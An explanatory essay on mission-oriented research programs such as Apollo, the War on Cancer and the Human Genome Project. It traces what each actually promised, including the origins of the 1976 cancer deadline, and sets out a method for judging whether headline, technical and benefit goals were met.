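# Mission-oriented technology programs and what became of their headline goals

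## What mission-oriented programs are and what their goals promise

A mission-oriented program is organised research and development aimed at a stated goal rather than at knowledge in general. The best-known example is Project Apollo, the American effort of the 1960s to land people on the Moon. Others include the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War; the War on Cancer, which President Richard Nixon opened in 1971; and the Human Genome Project, which set out to read the whole sequence of human DNA. Governments pay for most such programs and usually announce them publicly, so outsiders can compare the result with the promise. The Manhattan Project was an exception, staying secret until the United States used the bombs in August 1945. Politicians and journalists like to call mission-oriented programs "moonshots", though the Federation of American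 Scientists, in *The Science of Moonshots*, concedes that the word has become a marketing term for any ambitious science.

Mission-oriented programs are usually defined with the phrase "big science deployed to meet big problems". The OECD's *The Design and Implementation of Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* (2021) traces the phrase to the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who argued in 1967 that the large laboratories of the space and nuclear programs should turn to pollution and energy. Mariana Mazzucato's *Mission-oriented innovation policies* (2018) credits it to the economist Henry Ergas, writing in 1987. Ergas used the term "mission-oriented" more narrowly, for policies that concentrate decisions, money and participants on a few preferred technologies. Since the 1990s the term has moved back towards Weinberg's sense, and governments now apply it to climate change, ageing and disease.

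### Apollo, the War on Cancer and the Human Genome Project

In May 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a Moon landing by the end of the decade. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) ran Apollo with about $25 billion of federal money, at the prices of the time, and some 400,000 people worked on it at its peak. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, and the crew returned safely four days later.

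Nixon asked Congress for a national effort against cancer in January 1971 and signed the National Cancer Act that December. The Act strengthened the National Cancer Institute, a branch of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The institute's yearly budget has grown from about $230 million then to more than $7 billion now, not adjusted for inflation. The effort has no end date. Age-adjusted cancer mortality (deaths per 100,000 people, recalculated for a fixed age mix so that years can be compared) rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third.

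The Human Genome Project grew out of scientific meetings in 1985 and 1986. The Nobel laureate Renato Dulbecco, an early advocate, called it the best way to make progress in the War on Cancer and compared its significance to that of the space program. According to the National Academies' *Models of Large-Scale Science*, the molecular biologist Walter Gilbert estimated the cost at $3 billion, roughly a dollar for each chemical letter, and a 1988 expert report proposed spending $200 million a year for up to fifteen years. NIH and the US Department of Energy led the work, and laboratories in Britain, France, Japan and elsewhere joined. The partners announced a working draft in June 2000 and declared the sequence complete in April 2003, two years early, having read about 92 per cent of the genome.

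### Three layers of a promise

People who announce a mission-oriented program can promise three things at once, and they may keep one promise while breaking another. The *headline goal* is the goal the public heard in a speech, title or slogan. The *technical goal* is what the program undertook to build, find or complete. The *delivered benefit* is a measurable improvement in people's lives, such as fewer deaths or lower costs.

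Apollo's headline goal was nearly the same as its technical goal of landing people on the Moon. Kennedy offered Americans a lead over the Soviet Union, not longer lives or lower bills, and anyone with a television could check whether the landing had happened.

The genome project had an equally precise technical goal, a finished sequence, but much of its public appeal came from the treatments people expected to follow. Opponents pointed out early on that biologists had known the single-letter mutation behind sickle-cell anaemia for more than twenty years and still had no therapy based on it. Regulators approved the first gene therapies for the disease only in 2023.

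The headline goal of the War on Cancer was itself a benefit, the defeat of a disease. The program had no single technical goal, such as a machine or a data set, whose completion would achieve it. People also disagreed about what kind of research to fund. In *Public R&D and social challenges* (2012), Dominique Foray, David Mowery and Richard Nelson summarise a long struggle over NIH money. Members of Congress and disease charities wanted it spent on promising ways of dealing with particular diseases. Leading biomedical researchers replied that cures are nearly impossible to find without understanding how the disease works, and scientists who hold this view have traditionally managed the NIH.

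A program can also benefit people other than those its sponsors had in mind. By the same account, American agricultural research was meant to help farmers and food processors. But people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so higher productivity pushed prices down, and the main gains went to consumers while the number of farmers shrank. A headline goal that promises "benefits" without naming a recipient leaves open who will gain.

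### Who has to use the result

NASA both paid for the Saturn V rocket and flew it, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to buy one. Mowery, Nelson and Ben Martin argue in *Technology policy and global warming* that the most important feature Apollo and the Manhattan Project shared was that each aimed at a specific technical solution "for which the government was effectively the sole 'customer'". Engineers could therefore put performance ahead of price, and no household or firm had to replace a working machine with the new technology.

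Foray and colleagues, responding to calls for a new Manhattan or Apollo project against climate change, think both are the wrong model. The two historic programs ended when they reached their technical objectives, whereas climate change or a persistent disease calls for decades of work on many technologies. The federal government funded all the research for the atomic bomb and the moon landing, but private firms will have to fund a good part of the research on today's problems. Most of the people who decide whether to adopt a new technology are not the ones who funded it, and the technology has to displace something that already works and has powerful firms behind it.

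Mowery and colleagues explain what slows the adoption of clean energy. The price of fossil fuel leaves out the damage that burning it does, so the alternatives look expensive, and investors who expect few buyers put little money into them. A carbon tax would help but would not be enough, because early versions of almost any complex technology, such as the mainframe computers of the 1950s, are costly and unreliable. Prospective buyers compare them with equipment that decades of use have made cheap and dependable. New products also improve through use, as operators find faults and manufacturers correct them. Mowery and colleagues therefore argue for subsidising the first buyers, as Germany did with rooftop solar panels. Changes in political support cause further delay. US government spending on energy research rose with the oil crises of the 1970s, passed $10 billion a year (in 1992 dollars)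 around 1980, and had dropped below $6 billion by the mid-1980s.

The same difficulty arises in medicine, where a regulator has to approve a new drug, a doctor has to prescribe it, somebody has to pay for it, and the patient has to take it. *Uptake*, the share of potential beneficiaries who receive a product or practice, can therefore stay low long after the laboratory work has succeeded.

The distinction is one of degree. The genome project had many users from the start, but they were mostly scientists who wanted the data and could get it free, because the partners had agreed in 1996 to release sequences within 24 hours. Adoption by researchers was easy, but the project did not control adoption by patients and clinics.

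Foray and colleagues still write that mission-oriented programs "can be of great value if they are well designed". They recommend a design very different from Apollo's, with steady support for many competing technologies, public trials of new equipment in ordinary use, open access to results, measures that raise demand, and a central body that sets priorities while others carry out the work.

### What the OECD counts as a mission

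The OECD has formalised such ideas, defining a "mission-oriented innovation policy" as a coordinated package of policy and regulatory measures that mobilises science, technology and innovation for "well-defined objectives related to a societal challenge, in a defined timeframe". The definition comes with twelve design principles.

| Dimension | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic orientation | Legitimacy | A wide group, citizens included, agrees that the mission is needed |
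| | Directionality | A formal mission gives clear guidance |
| | Intentionality | Specific goals, with a timeline and milestones, follow from the mission |
| | Flexibility | Managers can revise targets and means |
| Policy coordination | Horizontality | Bodies in different policy fields align their plans |
| | Verticality | Different levels of government align theirs |
| | Intensity | These bodies take decisions jointly, and the decisions bind them |
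| | Novelty | Participants try several alternative solutions |
| Implementation | Policy-mix consistency | Funding, regulation and other measures cover the path from research to market |
| | Fundability | Public and private partners commit resources |
| | Evaluability | Indicators and evaluation procedures exist from the outset |
| | Reflexivity | Managers use the evaluations to reform the program |

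The OECD presents its definition as an ideal that few initiatives, if any, fully meet. In 2021 it found about 40 worldwide that came reasonably close. The definition is also narrower than ordinary usage. It excludes research programs with no formal link to innovation and market launch, which would seem to rule out the Human Genome Project. Apollo does not seem to fit either, because it addressed no societal challenge of the kind the OECD has in mind.

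A mission's goal is also expected to be clear, bold, relevant to society, ambitious but realistic, measurable and tied to a date, without prescribing the solution. Few of the initiatives the OECD examined had set goals like that. A later OECD study, *Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies for Net Zero* (2024), adds that objectives should name expected results, not money spent or actions taken. It also reports that missions often develop their objectives through their own deliberations instead of starting with them. That may be sensible management, but an outsider scoring the mission must then decide which version of the goal to use.

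A policy can be called a mission yet have few of the features in the table. The OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* warns of this practice, which it calls "mission-washing". It counts 241 active missions as of September 2025, down from 261 the year before.

### The case for missions, and the doubts

Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, has played a leading role in bringing missions back into government. She argues that innovation has a direction as well as a speed, and that governments influence the direction whether they mean to or not, so they should choose it openly. In her view, a government should pick a problem, leave open how to solve it, and support whichever firms and laboratories are willing to try. Firms invest where they expect growth, so a credible public goal can attract private investment that would not otherwise happen, which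 economists call crowding in. Missions also produce *spillovers*, benefits to people or firms outside the program.

The evidence for the promised economic gains is indirect. In *Directing Growth* (2025), Mazzucato cites research, some of it her own, in which public spending on research and development raised output and private research more than general public investment did. This supports public funding of research but does not show that organising the research around a mission adds anything. Mazzucato also says that the wider gains are not guaranteed and depend on contract conditions, such as a duty to share knowledge.

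Mariana Mazzucato's report for the European Commission, *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union* (2018), is stricter about goals than many of the policies it inspired. It says a mission needs a date and a target that is either binary, like a landing and safe return, or a number measured against a baseline, so that people can tell whether it succeeded. But the report also says that a mission that misses its objective may still count as at least a partial success if it produces spillovers across the economy. This makes the test much easier to pass, since almost any large research budget produces something useful to somebody. Missions can also easily get too much credit for spillovers. The report lists the integrated circuit as an Apollo spinoff, but engineers at two American companies had invented it by 1959, two years before Kennedy's speech, so Apollo could have sped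 up its development but not started it.

Mazzucato and Nelson agree on much about Apollo as a model. Nelson had asked years earlier why a country that could reach the Moon could not get rid of its slums. He answered that politics was part of the reason, but the larger reason was that the problem had no purely technological solution. Mazzucato quotes this answer with approval. Unlike the sceptics, though, she believes a well-designed mission can bring politics, regulation and changes in behaviour together with technology under one goal. The main dispute is whether a goal that broad can keep the clear finish line that made Apollo easy to judge.

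Some economists object that officials will pick winners and direct research from above, a charge the OECD considers hardly consistent with how missions work in practice. The OECD nonetheless grants that missions have not had time to prove themselves fully, and after listing their expected benefits it adds that "no mission should be held accountable for these promises". That is fair advice for designers, but taxpayers are entitled to hold a mission to the goal its sponsors announced. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, raises a more measured doubt. It argues that these programs are unique historical events, not a class of similar things, and that each needs its own case study.

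### The order of judgement

The first step in judging a program is to establish who promised what and when, and whether they promised a technical goal, a benefit or both. The next is to ask whether anyone could have reached the technical goal by the deadline with the means available or foreseeable at the time. The Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the entire brain on a computer, ended in 2023 after ten years and €1 billion without doing so. As the Federation of American Scientists recounts, critics had said from the start that the technology was nowhere near ready. If the technical goal was within reach, the last step is to trace every approval, purchase and change of habit needed for people to adopt the technology and benefit from it.

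What a goal promises has to be clear before anyone measures results, because the measure must fit the promise. The usual mistake is *measure substitution*, which replaces the measure a goal implied with one that is easier to improve. An example from Issues in Science and Technology is a count of newly approved drugs, which can rise while most of the patients who need the drugs cannot afford them. A benefit may also arrive without the program having produced it, so results need to be compared with the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the program. Finally, a program can score well against a goal that its managers adopted halfway through. This is an example of *goal drift*, a change in what a program pursues or counts as success, whether announced or not and whether for better or worse.

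The remaining steps draw on other cases. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a *reference class*, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the new one. Base rates deserve less weight if every moonshot really is unique, but a forecaster who ignores them has little to go on except the sponsors' hopes. The last step is the forecast, which adjusts the base rate to reflect the earlier findings about the program. The forecast matters most for programs whose results are still to come, such as the Genesis Mission, the American government's program for AI in science.

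## Finding out exactly what was promised

People who disagree about whether the War on Cancer failed often have different promises in mind. To identify a promise, an assessor should establish who made it, what outcome they promised, for whom, by what date, and how success would be measured. If the text doesn't answer one of these questions, the assessor should leave the answer blank. An assessor who fills it in with a date from a newspaper or a measure from a later report will be judging the program against a different promise.

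The first question matters because speakers differ in authority. A campaigner can raise hopes but cannot commit a laboratory to anything. A president can set a direction and ask for money, Congress decides whether to grant it, and a program's managers set targets for its staff. The founding texts of the cancer program came from people in all of these positions and promised different things.

### Where the 1976 date came from

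People associate the War on Cancer with a deadline of 1976, the bicentennial of American independence. The deadline came from the circle around Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for federal medical research since the 1940s. *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) traces her campaign to a 1968 book by the physician Solomon Garb, *Cure for Cancer: A National Goal*. Garb argued that scientists already had good leads and needed to exploit them, and that the space program had shown what money, a clear goal and an independent agency could do. Lasker gave copies to her friends and recruited Garb.

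Lasker's papers include a short, unsigned, undated memo that asks for a new commission and has the words "Conquest of Cancer as a National Goal by 1976" in its title. The National Library of Medicine lists Lasker as a contributor, so she or somebody working for her probably wrote it. The memo mentions the Moon landing of July 1969 as a past event and calls the cancer specialist Sidney Farber president of the American Cancer Society. By 9 December 1969 Lasker's allies were calling Farber its past president, so the memo was most likely written between those dates.

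The request in the surviving memo, for a commission appointed by the President, also fits that period. In an oral history that Columbia University recorded while she was still lobbying, Lasker (2006) described taking a memo with suggested names to Senator Ralph Yarborough, a Texas Democrat, whom she last saw in July. She then decided that a presidential commission might work better because, she said, Nixon would be more or less embarrassed to ignore his own commission's recommendations.

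This memo answers some of the five questions better than others. The speaker was a private campaigner. The promised outcome was "conquest", which the memo never defined. The beneficiaries were the 300,000 Americans who died of cancer each year. The year 1976 appears only in the title, where it could be the deadline for conquering cancer or for making the conquest a national goal. The weakest answer is the measure of success. The memo claimed that success would save 300,000 lives a year, which is every cancer death, but calculated the economic gain from an average of three extra years of life per patient. A patient who lives three years longer and then dies of cancer has benefited, but the number of cancer deaths is the same.

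The next version was clearer. On 9 December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which Lasker and her allies had just formed, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "Mr. Nixon: You Can Cure Cancer". Luke Quinn, one of Lasker's Washington lobbyists, wrote it. The committee asked why the country should not try to conquer cancer by its 200th birthday, which would mean making the disease "almost nonexistent", as smallpox, diphtheria and polio already were. Anyone could have checked that in 1976. But the committee was only proposing an attempt, and it had no program to run.

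Rettig recounts that Representative John Rooney, at Quinn's request, introduced a resolution in March 1970 declaring the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". Both chambers unanimously adopted a slightly amended version that summer. Rettig notes that nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute or the American Cancer Society called the idea preposterous, and that scientists also kept quiet.

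Later accounts tend to leave out some or all of this step. The Cancer History Project's *A document in perspective* attributes the promise of a cure by the Bicentennial to the most optimistic boosters of the Act, which understates the responsibility of the legislators who voted for that promise. The National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*, a web page with the text and history of the law, mentions the resolution but leaves out the year. However, a concurrent resolution of this kind only records the opinion of Congress. The president does not sign it, and it has no legal force.

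### From the panel to the Act

Yarborough meanwhile persuaded the Senate to create a Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer, with thirteen scientists and thirteen laypeople. Lasker recalled that Yarborough had one person in mind and that she gave him the other names. She and Laurance Rockefeller, who chaired the board of a New York cancer centre, picked several Republican businessmen to head off opposition from the Nixon administration. One of them, the investor Benno Schmidt, became the panel's chairman.

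At the panel's first meeting, in June 1970, Yarborough suggested that conquering cancer by 1976 would be a fitting tribute to the country. The panel's written instructions were to find ways to succeed "at the earliest possible time", according to the Cancer History Project, and did not mention 1976. *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (McKenzie, 1971), a briefing paper for Congress, shows that the panel's November report kept to that wording. In McKenzie's summary of the recommendations, 1976 appears only as a budget year, with the panel requesting $400 million for fiscal 1972, rising to $1 billion in fiscal 1976.

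"The earliest possible date" is too vague a deadline to check. The report does hint at a measure of success, however. The panel noted that doctors had cured about one in five cancer patients in 1930 and were now curing one in three. The American Cancer Society counted patients as "saved" if they were alive five years after treatment. A reader who took "conquest" to mean a rising cure rate would therefore check five-year survival, while a reader of the advertisement would check whether cancer had disappeared.

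The fight over the panel's report was mostly about organisation. The panel wanted to take the cancer institute out of NIH and make it an independent agency like NASA. According to Rettig, only five members favoured this when Schmidt first asked them, and Schmidt spent weeks persuading the scientists. NIH officials and university researchers fought the plan. The National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars* quotes James Shannon, a former director of NIH, who deplored science policy made by "uncritical zealots". Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill based on the panel's plan, while Nixon wanted a cancer program inside NIH that answered directly to the President. Under the compromise that Congress passed in December 1971, the institute stayed in NIH but sent its budget directly to the White House.

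Nixon's wording changed over the year. In the State of the Union address of 22 January 1971, he requested another $100 million for "an intensive campaign to find a cure", comparing the task to splitting the atom and reaching the Moon. Strictly, he promised only a campaign, which the government had the power to launch, but most listeners probably remembered the cure. Three weeks later his science adviser, Edward David, was more cautious, expecting researchers to solve the cancer problem piece by piece, perhaps over a long time, as the N.Z. Press Association reported in *U.S. campaign to conquer cancer* (1971).

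In his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971), issued on 11 May, Nixon asked for managers who had the cure of cancer as their "one goal", but warned of a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration". When he signed the Act on 23 December, in remarks filmed as *Nixon signing NCA* (1971), he spoke of a commitment "to attempt to find a cure" and said he did not want to raise false hopes. He assured patients that government and voluntary agencies would do everything they could. He named no date on either occasion, so these remarks don't support the claim that he promised to cure cancer by 1976.

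Nixon had worded the goal carefully, but in *The War against Cancer*, a 1986 speech, he recalled "high hopes" of finding a complete cure and admitted that "we have been disappointed in that respect", while claiming significant progress on prevention and treatment. The National Cancer Institute credits him with the phrase "war on cancer", but the Nixon Library's *War on Cancer*, a guide to his archives, states that neither the Act nor his administration used it.

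The Act contains no promise of a cure. Neither "cure" nor "conquest" appears in its provisions, although two of the bills that led to it were called the Conquest of Cancer Act and the Act to Conquer Cancer. Congress found only that new scientific leads "may significantly advance the time when more adequate preventive and therapeutic capabilities are available". The Act's stated purpose was to enlarge the powers of the cancer institute and NIH in order to advance the national effort.

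The dates in the Act concern funding and reporting. Congress authorised up to $1.59 billion over three fiscal years, allowed for fifteen new cancer centres, and required an advisory board to report by 31 January each year on progress towards the program's "objectives". The Act listed no objectives for the health of the population. The Senate committee that handled the bill conceded that scientific breakthroughs often come by luck and "cannot be forced", but it expected more money and better organisation to bring them sooner, though it did not say how much sooner.

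In 1975 the institute's director, Frank Rauscher, described the program as working towards the "ultimate conquest of cancer" by developing and applying the means to reduce incidence (new cases), morbidity (illness) and mortality. All three are measurable, but Rauscher attached no numbers to them. Commenting on this text for the Cancer History Project, the cancer specialist Otis Brawley presents reducing all three as Rauscher's understanding of the Act's goal. The Act contains no such sentence, so the source for holding the program to this goal is Rauscher's 1975 statement.

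### Kennedy's sentence and NASA's list

One sentence of John F. Kennedy's speech of 25 May 1961 contains the answers to nearly all five questions. He asked the nation to commit itself, "before this decade is out", to "landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to the Earth". Kennedy had the authority to propose the program, and Congress then paid for it. The outcome was a single event, and the measure was whether it happened. The decade ended in December 1969 on the usual reading, or a year later if it is counted from 1961, and the landing of July 1969 met both deadlines. He did not say clearly who would benefit, though the surrounding passage was about the contest with the Soviet Union.

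The sentence is also narrow, since its promise of safety covers only the return of a man who had landed. Three astronauts died in January 1967 when fire broke out in their spacecraft during a ground test. Their deaths do not break that promise, but an assessor scoring "safety" in general would have to count them.

In the same speech, Kennedy also asked for faster work on a nuclear-powered rocket called Rover and for money for communications and weather satellites. The satellites came into everyday use, but the government cancelled the nuclear rocket in 1973 before it had flown. Judged on everything Kennedy asked for, the speech had mixed results, even though the Moon landing was a triumph.

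NASA's own summary of Apollo lists four goals besides the landing and return: to establish technology for other national interests in space, to achieve American preeminence there, to explore the Moon scientifically, and to develop people's ability to work on its surface. The last two went well. Twelve astronauts worked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and the crews brought back about 380 kilograms of rock and soil. "Preeminence" has no measure, and almost any American success in space could count as technology for other national interests. NASA wrote the summary after the landing, so it shows how the agency saw Apollo but is poor evidence of what anyone had promised in 1961.

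### The genome project's targets and Clinton's promise

The managers of the Human Genome Project published their targets in five-year plans. The first, in 1990, covered preparatory work: maps of landmarks along the chromosomes, sequencing methods that would cost no more than 50 cents per chemical letter, and trial runs on human DNA and on simpler organisms. It called for a genetic map with 600 to 1,500 landmarks, and researchers had placed about 3,000 by September 1994. A revised plan followed in 1993.

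In the third plan, in 1998, the managers promised a working draft by the end of 2001 and the complete human sequence by the end of 2003, which are the dates people remember. They also wanted laboratories to be able to sequence 500 million letters a year for at most 25 cents each, and to map 100,000 places where one person's DNA commonly differs from another's by a single letter. The project met all of these targets, some by a wide margin. By early 2003, researchers had mapped 3.7 million such differences.

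How early the Human Genome Project finished, and whether it finished at all, depends on the exact wording of its goals. It ended two years ahead of its original fifteen-year schedule, but only about eight months ahead of the 1998 plan. The final scorecard, which the project's leaders published in 2003, gave the target as 95 per cent of the part of the genome that contains genes, at an accuracy of 99.99 per cent, and reported reaching 99 per cent of that part. The project had therefore met its target, although about 8 per cent of the whole genome was still unread, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not handle. Another group of researchers filled in nearly all of the missing sequence in 2022.

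None of these targets concerned patients. The medical promise came from President Bill Clinton, when he announced the draft at the White House on 26 June 2000. Clinton said genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". He expected it to affect everyone's life, and children's lives even more. He gave no date and no measure of success. His mention of children suggests a wait of a generation, but any deadline based on that would be the assessor's own.

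Francis Collins, who had led the American public effort and stood beside Clinton that day, later thought the President had been wise to leave out a timetable (Collins 2010, *Has the revolution arrived?*). Ten years on, Collins listed some real advances, such as new cancer drugs and tests that show which breast cancer patients need chemotherapy, but conceded that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". That is disappointing, but it cannot show that Clinton's promise failed, because Clinton never said when the revolution would come. For the same reason, a defender of the project can keep asking for more time indefinitely.

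### Choosing which text to score

The verdict on each program depends heavily on which text an assessor picks.

| Program | Text | What it promised | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Resolution of Congress, 1970 | Conquest by 1976 | Failure |
| | Panel of Consultants, 1970 | Conquest at the earliest possible date | Not achieved, but no deadline missed |
| | Nixon's speeches, 1971 | An all-out attempt to find a cure | Attempt made, no general cure |
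| | National Cancer Act, 1971 | More money, wider powers, new centres | Largely a success |
| Apollo | Kennedy's sentence, 1961 | A landing and safe return within the decade | Success |
| | Kennedy's whole speech, 1961 | Also a nuclear rocket and satellites | Mixed |
| Genome | Five-year plan, 1998 | Complete sequence by the end of 2003 | Success, if "complete" means the part with genes |
| | Clinton's speech, 2000 | A revolution in medicine | Undecided |

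The cancer program can be judged a failure or a success on the same facts, depending on the measure. The favourable verdict on the Act rests on things that governments can buy. Nixon said in a 1986 speech that the country had gone from three comprehensive cancer centres to more than twenty, and that the federal cancer budget had grown more than fivefold. He added that the death rate from cancer was still increasing.

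An assessor can avoid picking a convenient version of a promise by settling on the wording before looking at the results. Clinical trial researchers register their main outcome in advance for the same reason, since anyone who has seen the data can usually find some outcome that looks good. For each program, the assessor should write down the headline goal, the technical goal and the promised benefit, with the speaker and date of each, and then score them separately. An average would be meaningless, because a program can finish sequencing a genome without producing the treatment it promised.

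When two texts state different goals, the best choice is the last one that somebody with authority over the program issued before the work began. In a 1970 resolution, Congress told the public that the country could conquer cancer by 1976. The law it passed a year later had no date in it, so the enacted program did not miss a deadline in 1976, but the 1970 claim still deserves a separate score. When managers change a target after the work has started, the assessor should score both versions, as with the two finishing dates of the genome project.

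This rule works imperfectly for past programs, because everyone who studies Apollo already knows that the astronauts landed on the Moon. Researchers can compensate by publishing the verdict on every text, including the awkward ones, or by letting someone who does not know the outcome choose among them. For a new program, it is enough to save dated copies of the announcement, the law and the first work plan before any results come in.

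## Judging whether the technical goal can be reached by a deadline

After settling the wording of a promise, an assessor can ask whether anyone could have kept it by the deadline. Apollo is a good first case because officials asked this question before Kennedy made the promise, and their answers survive.

### What engineers knew in 1961

When Kennedy spoke to Congress on 25 May 1961, only one American had been to space, for fifteen minutes. Kantor and Whalley (2023) point out in *Moonshot* that the country was nowhere near able to reach the Moon.

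By 1961, engineers had been studying a Moon landing for years. *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (Logsdon, 1970) describes how the Army and the Air Force both planned lunar landings after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. One Army plan, from Wernher von Braun's team of German rocket experts, called for twelve men to occupy a lunar outpost by the end of 1966. NASA adopted a landing as its long-term goal in 1959. President Eisenhower's science advisers estimated the cost at $34 billion to $46 billion, and he refused to spend that much on a project with so little scientific value. In February 1961, a NASA group under the engineer George Low reviewed the existing studies and concluded that astronauts could land by 1967.

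Kennedy hesitated until the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April. Eight days later Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a space laboratory, a flight around the Moon, an uncrewed landing, or a crewed landing and return. Von Braun told Johnson that the crewed landing, the hardest of these, offered an excellent chance of beating the Soviets. It needed rockets with about ten times the performance of those the Soviets were flying, so both countries would have to build new ones and the Soviet lead would matter much less. He thought Americans could land in 1967 or 1968 with a crash program.

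Logsdon concludes that the Moon landing required no breakthroughs, only an extension of technology that engineers were already developing or studying. Lambright argues in *Managing America to the Moon* that NASA needed substantial advances in rocketry, heat-resistant materials and computers, and that success was possible but "by no means assured". They can both be right, because engineers knew what they had to build and which physical laws it would obey, but not whether they could make it reliable in time. NASA missed its own target of 1967 by two years, and the project met its deadline partly because Kennedy had promised a landing within the decade rather than by 1967.

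### Choosing a route

NASA had not yet decided how to get to the Moon. One plan, direct ascent, called for an enormous new rocket named Nova and a spacecraft that would land whole and fly home. Earth-orbit rendezvous would use smaller rockets to launch the parts of a Moon ship, which crews would assemble in orbit before setting off. Lunar-orbit rendezvous would keep a mother ship circling the Moon while a light lander took two astronauts down and back. NASA soon dropped Nova because it would take too long to develop. After a long internal argument, the agency chose lunar-orbit rendezvous in 1962, mainly because it saved weight.

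The saving can be calculated from an equation that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903. To change its speed by Δv, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at speed v must start with e^(Δv/v) times its final mass. Descending from lunar orbit and climbing back each take a change of roughly 2 kilometres per second, and the lander's exhaust left at about 3 kilometres per second. The round trip therefore requires a starting mass e^(4/3), or about 3.8, times the final mass, so each kilogram that goes down and returns needs almost three kilograms of propellant. The Apollo command module, which carried the heat shield and parachutes for the return to Earth, weighed nearly six tonnes. Leaving it in lunar orbit saved roughly 16 tonnes of propellant, and the Saturn V could send only about 45 tonnes towards the Moon in total.

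The drawback was that the lander's crew would have to find the mother ship and dock with it some 380,000 kilometres from Earth. In 1962 nobody had done this even in Earth orbit. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, opposed the choice largely because of the risk. The dispute reached Kennedy, who backed James Webb, the head of NASA.

### Testing in stages, and the fire

NASA could practise rendezvous in Earth orbit long before it had a lander. Project Mercury, which ended in 1963, had shown that one astronaut could survive and work in orbit for more than a day. NASA created the two-person Project Gemini to fill the gap between Mercury and Apollo. Two Gemini spacecraft met in orbit in December 1965. Neil Armstrong and David Scott made the first docking in March 1966, but a stuck thruster then sent them spinning and forced them to return early. Other Gemini crews practised spacewalks and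 stayed in orbit for up to two weeks, longer than a trip to the Moon would take. Robotic probes photographed possible landing sites, and Surveyor 1 landed gently on the Moon in June 1966, easing fears that a spacecraft might sink into deep dust.

The worst accident happened in a test that NASA did not consider hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. On 27 January 1967 Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside an Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad. Technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, in which nylon and Velcro burn fiercely. A fire started, probably from an electrical fault. The hatch opened inwards and the rising pressure held it shut, so the three men could not get out and died. Mercury and Gemini crews had sat in pure oxygen on the pad without harm, so the practice looked safe. Testing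 in stages reveals only the faults that a test happens to trigger, and this one needed a source of ignition.

NASA's engineers fitted a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, replaced much of the flammable material, protected the wiring, and used a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen in the cabin at launch. No Apollo crew flew until October 1968. Even then, the program received the money and support it needed, according to *Chariots for Apollo* (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, 1979).

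Uncrewed tests continued during the delay. In November 1967 NASA launched the first Saturn V with all three stages live, instead of testing them one at a time, and the flight succeeded. The second, in April 1968, shook violently and lost two engines, but NASA still put a crew on the third. Apollo 7 tested the command module in Earth orbit. Apollo 8 took one around the Moon that December, earlier than planned, because the lander was late. Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 flew one to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. By July 1969 the final descent and landing were almost the only parts of the journey that NASA had not rehearsed in space.

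### Money and people

NASA's share of federal spending rose from about 0.9 per cent in 1961 to 4.4 per cent in 1966, according to Kantor and Whalley. Its own staff grew from 10,200 in 1960 to 34,300 in 1965, and its contractors' staff from 30,500 to a peak of 376,700. These figures cover the whole agency, but about three-fifths of NASA's spending between 1960 and 1973 went to Apollo and related programs.

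Published totals for Apollo itself range from about $19 billion to $28 billion. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, rebuilt the accounts from NASA's yearly budget submissions and found that the differences come mostly from which costs people include. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives the results and adjusts them using NASA's index of aerospace costs.

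| What the total includes | Dollars of the time | 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft, rockets, development and operations | $20.6 billion | $249 billion |
| The same, plus ground facilities, salaries and overhead | $25.8 billion | $309 billion |
| The same, plus Gemini and the robotic lunar probes | $28.0 billion | $338 billion |

NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion, close to the middle row. Dreier warns against a widely copied table that leaves out all indirect costs, mixes money requested with money contracted, and shows no spending on the Saturn I before fiscal 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961. The largest total, which includes Gemini, is best for judging readiness because Apollo could not have used lunar-orbit rendezvous without the practice Gemini provided. Even that total is well below what Eisenhower's advisers had expected. The early forecasts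 therefore overestimated the cost, though they underestimated the time needed.

Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, when engineers still had time to act on what they found. The Planetary Society notes that few NASA programs since have had the money they needed so early, and that most of them missed their original schedules. Webb worked hard to keep Congress willing to pay. He placed a new space centre near Houston, home of the congressman who chaired the House subcommittee on NASA's budget. In 1962 his head of human spaceflight, Brainerd Holmes, thought Apollo was falling behind schedule and wanted more money, but Webb refused to ask for it because he wanted Congress to trust NASA's estimates. Kennedy backed Webb again, and Holmes soon left.

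### Five tests of readiness

Apollo had five advantages that an assessor can look for in any technical goal with a deadline. Scientists already understood the basic science, so engineers could calculate what a landing would require before anyone had tried one. Success would be easy to recognize. The problem could be split into parts, such as docking, that crews could test early and cheaply. NASA controlled the whole program and could settle disputes between the teams working on different parts. The program also had enough funding to meet its deadline.

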